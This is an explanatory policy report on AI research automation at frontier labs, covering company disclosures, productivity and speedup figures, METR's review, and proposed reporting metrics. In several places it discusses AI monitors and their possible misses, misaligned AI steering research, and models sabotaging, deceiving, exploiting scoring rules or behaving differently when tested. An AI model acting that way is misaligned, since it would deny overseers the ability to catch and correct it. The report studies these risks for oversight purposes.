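# What governments can see of AI research automation: company disclosure and options for targeted reporting

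## What AI research automation is and why governments cannot see it

AI research automation is any use of AI that speeds up the scientific and engineering work of improving AI systems. That work includes collecting data, inventing training methods, designing chips and building tools for models to use. The term covers a programmer who has a chatbot write a few lines of code for a training run, and it would also cover a laboratory in which AI systems ran every step without people. It excludes AI that helps chemists or drug companies with their own research.

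The definition comes from *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The report draws no sharp line between AI that assists researchers and AI that replaces them, because daily work mixes the two. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) counts safety and security research as part of AI research and development (R&D), while CSET's wording covers work that improves capabilities. The leading companies already automate research under either definition, so a government learns almost nothing by asking whether a company does so. It needs to know how much of the work AI does and who checks it.

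The most advanced stage of AI research automation is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. The early computer scientist I. J. Good wrote in 1964 that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion". OpenAI and Anthropic are two of the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and neither claims to have reached this stage. Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* in September 2026 that Anthropic's model Claude did not work fully autonomously in any of the research areas the company had measured.

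### A working day at a lab

In 2026, both companies described their internal work in enough detail to piece together a typical day. Suppose a researcher suspects that a new way of filtering training data will make the next model better at mathematics. Choosing that question is her part of the job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides research into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) and reports that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text that the company's AI agents produced.

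She describes the experiment to a coding agent, a language model that can write files, run commands and work for hours, and the agent writes the code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, and one employee had not written any code for about five months. A second AI system checks the proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it is added to the codebase. She may have four or more agents working at once.

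Agents also run the experiments and fix them when they break. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and very little explanation. In about two hours, Claude tested one setting after another, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the problem and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that the same work would take a person two to three days. At OpenAI, one team has stopped holding office hours for colleagues with broken experiments.

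She spends the afternoon steering agents. OpenAI found that more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully, and that would take a person four to eight hours, had needed at least one human intervention. People also judge which results to believe, which idea to pursue and whether to scale it up. The division of work between people and agents is shifting, though. In an Anthropic project on an open problem in AI safety, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and Claude-based agents then designed every experiment. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

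All of this comes from the companies themselves, and some of the measurement is circular because a Claude model judged whether Claude's coding sessions had succeeded. CSET's workshop, described below, partly corroborates the companies' accounts. Participants from the companies confirmed in private that the heavy use is real, and one said he had generated about a thousand new training environments with internal tools, far more than he could have made alone.

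Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before or without public release. The company's researchers may therefore be using a model that customers cannot buy. Anthropic's charts, for example, list its Mythos Preview model twice, once for the period when only staff had access and once for the released version.

### Why governments care

Toner and colleagues give two reasons for concern. The more immediate one is that people lose oversight of the research. Researchers already struggle to understand everything today's models produce. As agents take over more steps, the process produces less that a person can read and leaves less time to read it, and competition discourages anyone from slowing down to look. A company that follows its own research less closely will be worse at spotting harms in the resulting models. Several workshop attendees raised the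 second, more speculative concern, that an AI system with goals its developers never intended could steer the automated research towards those goals.

Chan and colleagues describe the problem as an "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation can change either amount. Agents leave extensive logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which no employee would accept. Agents might also free researchers to spend more time checking. But they produce more code and experiments per hour, all of which need checking, and researchers could instead use the freed time to make the next model stronger. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck. Chan and colleagues found little data on whether the gap is growing overall.

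The other reason is that faster research would leave governments less time to respond. New capabilities would arrive sooner and closer together, including the ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, illustrated this with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which brought a marked jump in what frontier models can do in cybersecurity. In the most worrying scenarios, jumps of that size would come every week or every day. Institutions already take years to understand a new technology and respond to it, and they do not speed up to match faster research. Hurried officials may adopt rules that are too broad or unenforceable.

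When IFP wrote, it was unclear how much of this acceleration had already begun. Anthropic's benchmarking suggested a steeper trend beginning with the Mythos models, while independent benchmarking by the research organisation Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up. To settle the disagreement, a government would need data from inside the companies.

### How change could go unnoticed

Outsiders have mostly learned what AI can do by using it. OpenAI turned this into a principle called iterative deployment, which means releasing systems step by step so that society has time to adjust. This depends on companies releasing their best models fairly soon after building them. Research automation gives them a reason not to, because a model that speeds up research is worth most to its owner while rivals lack it. Toner and colleagues therefore warn of "major strategic surprise", in which research accelerates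 enormously in secret and has few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate outside the company, when their impact is suddenly very large.

The essay *AI Isn't Just Improving* cites a 2026 paper by Field, Douglas and Krueger in which 17 of 25 researchers thought that companies or governments would increasingly reserve advanced coding and AI research systems for internal use. In November 2026 the news site Axios reported, citing unnamed insiders, that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more capable than their public ones, according to Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*. TRT Haber's *Axios*, a Turkish summary of the same report, mentions discussion of keeping the most advanced future models for internal use only. Because the insiders are anonymous, the report is weak evidence of how large any gap between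 internal and public models is.

In the Axios account, the motive was safety, because staff doubted they could control the models well enough to release them. So caution, like competition, can widen the gap. A company that withholds a dangerous model from the public may still use it for research, and the public then has no product from which to infer that the model exists.

Public and internal versions can also differ in their safeguards. AI research fellows Alan Chan and Sam Manning told Gioino (*We can't trust them completely*, 2026) that companies often have not deployed safeguards internally. An outside tester who examines only the public product may therefore see a system with more safeguards than the one doing the research.

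Even a company's more generous disclosures leave outsiders guessing about the causes of what they see. When OpenAI published a chart of its researchers' daily spending on agents, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) noticed a steep climb from late July. His best guess was that employees had just gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra, but the chart alone could not confirm this.

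Secrecy matters more if there is a lag between automated research and its effects elsewhere. An AI system that excels at AI research might still need new data, or slow trial and error, before it could change medicine or manufacturing. CSET's report suggests that such a lag may give governments time to make policy, but they could use that time only if they knew the lag had started.

### The July 2025 workshop

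The CSET report grew out of a day-and-a-half closed-door meeting in July 2025 with participants from frontier AI companies, government, academia and civil society. The participants, who included leading AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters, held differing views. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that predicts slow change, took part in the discussions. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid change, helped write the report.

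Participants agreed that frontier companies already used their own best models to build better ones, and that each generation took on tasks that had previously needed people. Most thought this would continue. They broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that the possibility justifies preparing now. They also wanted better indicators, meaning measurable signs of how far automation has gone or how it affects progress and oversight.

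The deepest disagreement was over where the trend leads. One group expected rapid progress to systems far more capable than people in every domain. The other expected slower progress that levels off with AI still short of human performance in some key areas. Each side could interpret the same evidence to fit its view. For example, models at the time struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Those who expected slow progress saw this as a sign of limited intelligence, while those who expected fast progress saw it as a fault in the software tools. Toner and colleagues concluded that new data might not settle the argument in advance. A government could therefore receive every figure it asked for under a reporting scheme and still not know whether an explosion was coming.

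Participants also disagreed about whether skill at AI research would carry over to other fields. Most favoured more transparency, but they differed on whether to make it compulsory and on what companies should tell the public rather than only the government. Some feared that a legal duty to disclose would make companies more guarded in informal conversations. The workshop produced no strong recommendations.

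### Why voluntary information is patchy

Evidence about research automation depends heavily on voluntary disclosure, meaning what companies choose to publish or share without a legal duty. Toner and colleagues say this evidence is patchy because companies have weak incentives to collect data, the data they do collect is sensitive, and they are tempted to share it selectively.

The incentive problem affects which figures are available. Some companies regularly publish scores on coding tests, but far less is available on how often human reviewers miss AI-made errors, which bears directly on oversight. To find out, a company would have to re-examine finished work for errors its reviewers missed. Chan and colleagues rank such retrospectives as the most laborious of the oversight measures they recommend to companies. OpenAI makes a similar concession about its own figures, saying that the amount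 of code is easy to count but hard to interpret, and that measures closer to research progress are difficult to develop and validate.

In November 2026, the non-profit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) published a study of Anthropic, based on extensive access to the company. It found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic redacted commercially sensitive data from the public version, so readers cannot check this finding against the evidence that METR saw. Critics complained that the study lacked rigour, and *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, largely blames the redactions for those complaints, though a rival's employee is not a neutral judge of Anthropic's candour.

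As an example of selective sharing, CSET's report mentions stories that attract investment, but it names no company. The closest case, from the same essay, is a filing for Anthropic's planned stock-market listing. In it, days before the METR study, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI. The case shows that a statement of obvious interest to governments can become public in a document for investors, with its timing set by the share sale. It is not evidence that Anthropic slanted anything, and a company that misleads investors in such a filing faces legal liability.

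Companies have published much more since the workshop. Fortune (2026) called OpenAI's September account "unusually granular", and OpenAI wants the law to require public tracking of progress towards recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published the same month, begins by acknowledging that the world cannot see what happens inside AI labs. These disclosures weaken the claim that companies collect no data, but each company can still choose its own measures and stop publishing when it likes.

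### What no government is known to receive

IFP compared the information that would be useful with what US federal and state law requires, and found that the vast majority of it falls under no disclosure requirement. California and New York oblige frontier developers to publish safety frameworks that extend to internal models, but IFP found nothing in either law specific to automated research. CSET's report had reached a similar view of California's law and of the European Union's code of practice. On the public record, no government routinely receives these facts from frontier developers:

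- which research tasks a company hands to AI, and how often a person reviews or corrects the work;
- how much computing power goes to experiments that AI designed, compared with those that people designed;
- how far the best internal model is ahead of the best public one;
- how the number of human research staff changes as the use of AI grows;
- how fast the company's models are improving, and what drives the improvement.

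Officials may know some of this informally. Workshop attendees with government experience spoke well of companies' willingness to share information with agencies, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests advanced AI models, has voluntary technical partnerships with developers. But what officials learn this way depends on their knowing what to ask and on the company's current goodwill. The answers also may not be comparable with other companies' answers, or with the same company's answers six months earlier.

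## What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have published

Most public figures on AI research automation come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which released nearly all of them in 2026. Google has published the share of its new code that AI generates. The figures cover how much of the work AI does, how well it does that work, and how much it speeds up research. The speedup matters most to a government deciding how quickly it must act, but the evidence on it is the most disputed.

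### How much of the work AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index, which gives the share of its research that Claude leads as a single percentage. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI works with no person involved. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the definition of AL4, in which the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". An AL5 system would find a problem, decide what work it required, build and test a solution, and put it into use, all on its own.

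To build the index, Anthropic had its own models rate its work against the scale, using internal records that included Slack messages. Claude led less than 1% of the measured work in February 2026 and 26% in August. By August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so about two-thirds was at AL3, one level below "leads". The line between those two levels depends on judgements such as whether the AI did a large portion of a task or most of it, so a slightly more generous rater could raise the index a good deal without any change in the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standard methods.

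Any such percentage also depends on the unit of work. Suppose Claude leads nine one-hour debugging jobs while a person spends 27 hours redesigning a training method. Claude has led 90% of the tasks but 25% of the hours, and may have contributed much less than 25% of the progress toward the next model. Anyone comparing Anthropic's index with a future one from another company would need to know how each weighted its tasks.

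*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), by the blogger thezvi, quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of this trend, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that researchers can hand over the remaining tasks about as easily as the earlier ones. But OpenAI expects the hardest tasks to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck.

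Code is easier to count. Anthropic says it can attribute to Claude more than 80% of the lines of code merged into production in May 2026, up from the low single digits before it previewed its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have also publicly given a figure of 90% or more, but they were including scripts and experimental code. The lower figure is conservative in another way, because ordinary software, not people, generated some of the remaining lines.

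Bodkin and colleagues cite statements by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as evidence that AI writes 75% or more of new code at those companies too. Google's engineers also write software for search, advertising and phones, so AI's share of the company's new code reveals little about how much of the work on its Gemini models AI does. Bodkin and colleagues' review of what companies report about productivity, agent use and human intervention discusses only Anthropic and OpenAI. It was not a search of every company's publications, so the omission of Meta and xAI is weak evidence about what those two companies publish.

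OpenAI also counts the time agents spend running. By mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation were running for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, total agent time had been below total human time. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000.

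Running time is an input, so an agent that spends six hours on a failed approach adds as much to the total as one that spends six hours on a good one. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* makes the related point that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Anthropic's nearest equivalent is a count of about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. Nobody can convert that count into OpenAI's ratio without knowing how many hours people worked alongside the agents.

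### How well it does the work

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it repeats one test. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

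Because the task stays the same, the test compares successive Claude models fairly. But the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up in real training. Engineers have presumably already made many of the easy improvements to the code that trains a commercial model.

Another Anthropic test measured judgement, the part of research that people still mostly do themselves. The company found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked each what it would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better. The best model of November 2025 was rated better than the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview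 64% of the time.

Anthropic had chosen moments when the researcher could have done better. When it repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. The first result is therefore useful for measuring progress between models, but it is poor evidence that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff, and the 20% figure is evidence against that claim.

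The most striking result came from the AI safety project described earlier, in which agents designed every experiment to find out how well a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. The floor for scoring was the weak supervisor's own performance, and the ceiling was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between floor and ceiling in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. Few research problems have a floor and a ceiling that a machine can score, which limits how far the result applies to everyday research. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

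OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had set that goal in October 2025, with a deadline of September 2026. OpenAI uses the term for a system that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

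OpenAI therefore set the target, wrote the definition and judged the result. The claim would also be hard to disprove, because the definition does not specify how often the system must succeed at tasks lasting several days or how much direction a person may give. OpenAI's data on interventions help a little. The company used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would take a person and to judge whether the agent had succeeded and whether a researcher had stepped in. Researchers often intervened in tasks of four to eight hours, which is consistent with the definition because an intern works under direction. But those tasks are shorter than the definition's, which last a few days.

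OpenAI also reports that success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (Ramez Naam, 2026) is more sceptical and reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Neither reading settles how fast the agents are improving. OpenAI's graph leaves out sessions with an uncertain outcome, which may well be the hardest to judge. Researchers also tend to hand over more difficult work as agents get better, and two tasks that each take a person six hours can differ greatly in difficulty. Success rates could therefore stay flat while agents improve, or rise because the mix of tasks changed.

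### How much faster research goes

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because it is based on lines of code regardless of quality. In March 2026 the company polled 130 people across its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thought the real figure was somewhat lower.

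The estimates had risen by the autumn. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would have been without AI. That figure comes from informal Slack polls and interviews. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report that relied partly on a staff survey. It found that the survey gave little evidence about overall risk, and criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

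Even accurate answers would not reveal how fast the company's research moves. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law from computing, under which the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If AI makes a fraction *p* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. For example, if AI makes half of a research programme 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole programme runs about 1.85 times as fast. Even if the first half took no time, the programme would run only twice as fast. A researcher can truthfully report a very large gain on her own tasks while the company's progress rises far less, because she still waits for computing power or code review.

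OpenAI has the same difficulty with its count of experiments. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. The rise coincided with heavier use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but the company's computing power had also grown substantially, which would allow more experiments even if no agent helped to run them.

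A doubling matters to Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing dangerous capabilities, treats "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress as a warning threshold. Anthropic's public Risk Report of August 2026 said AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares that sentence with the private version, which METR had read. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

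Both versions of the Risk Report are compatible with the same data, but a reader of the public version would conclude that Anthropic was still some way from the threshold, while a reader of the private version would conclude that it might have reached it. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed the public better than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's broader verdict that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. They disagreed about the threshold, which METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed.

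System cards, which developers publish with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards, had given other figures. thezvi cites an estimate of at least 1.5 times in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and one of about 1.7 times in the card for a smaller Haiku model. Neither estimate shows that progress had doubled, but "at least 1.5" does not rule it out, and a threshold of two is hard to apply to an estimate that uncertain.

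### Why the inside and outside trends differ

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look at these questions that any outside group has published. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they conducted about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

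METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before relies heavily on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that Anthropic maintains. METR estimates that scores on this version have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Epoch AI devised the original index to combine results from many benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models, into one score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which received funding from Google DeepMind, describes the method and finds that it can detect a rapid acceleration. The method makes no assumption about how abilities grow over time or with computing power.

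Epoch AI's index showed no recent speed-up, as the Institute for Progress noted in August. One reason for the difference is that outsiders can test only models they have access to. METR had scores for three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. According to thezvi, the unreleased models make it untenable to argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate, though someone looking only at public models could still argue this.

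METR's result also depends on which models it compares. When it included models from every developer, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times, and Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, in which case part of the apparent speed-up comes from a starting point that was too low. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the rivals' scores a poor guide. Other reasonable choices in the analysis produced accelerations from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and the two ends of that range would call for very different responses from a government.

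In notes on the Mythos Preview system card, hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* lists further weaknesses in Anthropic's index. Most benchmarks are too easy for Mythos Preview, which makes its score less certain. Few tests and models appear in both the internal and the public data, so the two are only weakly linked. The index's slope reflects the research that went into building a model, so it cannot capture what the model later contributes to research. When Mythos Preview raised the score, it had barely begun to affect Anthropic's research.

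A steeper trend could have several causes. When Mythos appeared, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* noted that Anthropic had been lagging on Epoch's index and might just have caught up. Anthropic might also have used an unusually large amount of computing power on one model. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested that it was about five times as large, and a company cannot repeat that jump every few months. Todd doubted that AI was already making Anthropic's researchers three times as fast. Anthropic also attributed the bend in its trend to advances by human researchers.

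METR's later work counts against some of this. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, although other factors probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, by simple arithmetic AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Whether Anthropic has reached its "factor of 2" threshold would then depend on whether the company counts all of the acceleration or only the part that AI caused.

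### Figures on oversight

Anthropic has published several figures on how it monitors its agents. A monitor checks every action on its main internal platform before the agent carries it out. In August 2026 Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions, of which the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 that month. A slower system checks records of agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review. Mint reports that about 50 of the most serious cases a week reach a person, or one in 2,000 of those the system flags.

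A low blocking rate could mean that the agents rarely attempt harmful actions or that the monitor often misses them. Telling these apart requires an estimate of how many harmful actions the monitor misses. Anthropic could get one by planting such actions and counting how many the monitor catches.

In a similar study of past software bugs, the company found that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its claude.ai website. All of those bugs had reached production, so the result shows that AI review can add protection, though roughly two-thirds of them would still have got through. The study concerned a consumer website, where a bug eventually causes a visible failure, whereas a subtle error in a training experiment may never cause one.

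Anthropic also estimated that safety work received about 6% of its computing power for AI R&D in one week of July 2026, and about 12% of the part that AI-driven research used. The company calls these estimates conservative and adds that some safety research depends more on people than on computers. Data from a single week cannot show whether the share is rising or falling.

The figures don't measure how well people understand the work they approve. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the rate of human intervention comes closest to measuring this, but a researcher may intervene because she understands the code or only because the output looks wrong. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". In an earlier study of its own staff, Anthropic found that some worried about losing technical skill or becoming less able to supervise Claude's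 output. Bodkin and colleagues note that neither company has proposed a level of these metrics at which it would limit its research.

OpenAI's account measures the effect of restricting a model. On 7 August 2026, after early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, the company required researchers to run it in more secure environments. Over the following week, the number of graphics processing units (the chips used for AI training) allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI tracked. Researchers largely moved the computing power to other models, whose allocation rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the decline. A government that watched only total computing use would therefore have seen little change. OpenAI also appears able to track, week by week, which class of model its research chips are serving.

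### The figures side by side

| Source | Measure | Definition | Period | Who measured or checked it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, via Mint | 26% of AI R&D "led" by Claude | Work at AL4, with a person supervising and approving | August 2026; under 1% in February | Anthropic's own models rated the work | Whether the supervisors understood the work |
| Anthropic | More than 80% of merged code | Lines merged into production and attributed to Claude | May 2026 | Anthropic; METR later saw internal code data | The code's value to research |
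| Anthropic | Training code 52 times as fast | Average speed-up of a small, fixed training program | April 2026; 3 times in May 2025 | Anthropic, with fixed correctness checks | The effect on real training runs |
| Anthropic, via Brinsa | Research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" | The company's estimate of AI's effect on its research speed | August 2026 | METR, using a private version | The central estimate and range, in the public version |
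| METR | Models improving about twice as fast | Progress on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | October 2026 | METR, using Anthropic's data | Most of the key evidence, which Anthropic redacted |
| OpenAI | "Automated research intern" achieved | Well-defined tasks under human direction, some lasting a few days | September 2026 | OpenAI | A required success rate and a limit on human help |
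| OpenAI | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | Total agent running time divided by human working time | Mid-August 2026 | OpenAI | How much of the running time was useful |
| OpenAI | Interventions in over half of successful tasks | Tasks that would take a person four to eight hours | Six months of 2026 | OpenAI, using an AI classifier | Why people intervened |
| Google, via Bodkin and colleagues | 75% or more of new code | Share of the company's new code that AI writes | 2026 | Google | The share of AI research in that code |

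Adding these figures together would count the same work several times. Suppose an agent spends three hours writing a training script, merges it and starts one experiment, which may fail. At Anthropic, that session could still raise both the share of merged code and the automation index. At OpenAI, it would still add to agent running time and the number of experiments.

The figures cannot be used to rank the companies either. Anthropic's share rises from 80% to 90% or more when scripts and experimental code count, a larger change than the gap between its 80% and Google's 75%. The populations differ as well. OpenAI uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. A company that defined the word more narrowly could report a quite different median even if its staff worked in the same way. OpenAI's data also cover most, but not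 all, use of coding agents.

Comparing one company with itself over time works better if the method stays fixed. Anthropic's training-code test meets that condition, but the automation index may not, because the rater is an AI model and replacing it with a newer one could change the score. Chan and colleagues have proposed 14 metrics for companies and governments to track. They add that existing data, mostly benchmark scores, may not reflect how companies use AI in practice.

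### The companies' case

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish much more than any law requires. Anthropic plans to update its measurements regularly and has urged other laboratories to publish comparable ones. OpenAI favours a legal duty to disclose and has promised to keep publishing without one, while protecting security and proprietary information.

Most of the caveats about these figures come from the companies themselves. Anthropic called its eightfold rise in code an overstatement and published the follow-up test in which its models usually lost to a researcher's good idea. OpenAI said its growth in computing power might explain the rise in experiments. A company interested only in impressing investors could have left these caveats out, though each company still chose what to measure.

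Anthropic also gave METR access to internal data and let it reach an unwelcome conclusion about the company's Risk Report. METR described the access as unprecedented, although thezvi notes that Anthropic withheld some information it considered too sensitive. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Their agreement allowed METR to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it.

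Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that the missing details were commercially sensitive, and that explaining what was driving the speed-up could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company has separately committed to embedding outside evaluators in its operations.

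The roadmap argument is strongest against publishing methods, such as a new training technique. It is weaker against publishing a central estimate with its range, which the public Risk Report lacked, because this would do little to help a rival copy the research. It is also weaker against confidential reporting, because a government could read the details without passing them to Anthropic's competitors.

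## Which indicators would show how far automation has gone

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics that would give companies a common set of measures. Five come from experiments on AI systems, two from staff surveys, three from records of daily operations, and four from company-wide data on staffing, spending and rules. Together they track how much of the research AI does, how fast AI is progressing, and how well people oversee the work.

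Chan and colleagues also estimate how feasible it is to collect each metric and how sensitive the results would be. A sensitive result might help a competitor, embarrass the company or expose a security weakness.

| Group | Metric | What a company would measure | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Research-task tests | AI's scores on tasks such as coding and reproducing published papers | High | Low |
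| Experiments | Team comparisons | Results of people alone, AI alone and mixed teams on the same tasks | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Experiments | Oversight tests | Share of deliberate sabotage attempts that the company's safeguards catch | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Experiments | Misalignment tests | Models' tendency to deceive, sabotage or exploit scoring rules | High | Low to moderate |
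| Experiments | Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Surveys | Staff views | Researchers' own estimates of how they use AI and how much it helps | High | Low |
| Surveys | High-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run | Low to moderate | High |
| Operations | Researcher time | Share of working time spent on each activity | Moderate | Low to moderate |
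| Operations | Oversight retrospectives | Share of AI-produced work with defects, by level of review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Operations | Subversion incidents | Number and severity of AI attempts to undermine real research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Organisation | Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Organisation | Compute distribution | Computing power used for each activity | Moderate to high | High |
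| Organisation | Capital share | Computing costs as a share of research spending | High | Moderate |
| Organisation | Permission lists | Actions that agents may take, and the human approval each requires | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

Test scores and staff opinions are the two metrics with low sensitivity, and companies already publish some of both. Test scores are leading indicators, meaning they can change before automation happens, because a model has to be capable of a task before a company can automate it. But tests rarely include the vague goals and long projects of real research. Some test questions also leak into training data, and models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently during them.

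Data on time, staffing and spending describe real work, but they change only after automation has happened. Chan and colleagues warn that by the time these data look alarming, there may be much less time to intervene. Headcount can also be misleading. A company close to full automation might still be hiring, because AI may make the remaining human tasks more valuable before it takes them over.

### Decisions and permissions

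Many published figures count how much work AI does, and these counts are reaching their limits. AI's share of new code, for example, cannot rise much further once it passes 90%. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research argue in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) that ratios of AI work to human work will soon be uninformative because agents produce so much. They cite a mathematical project in which OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours, generating text that would take one person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read full-time. Pistillo and colleagues would concentrate instead on who reviews the work and who makes the decisions.

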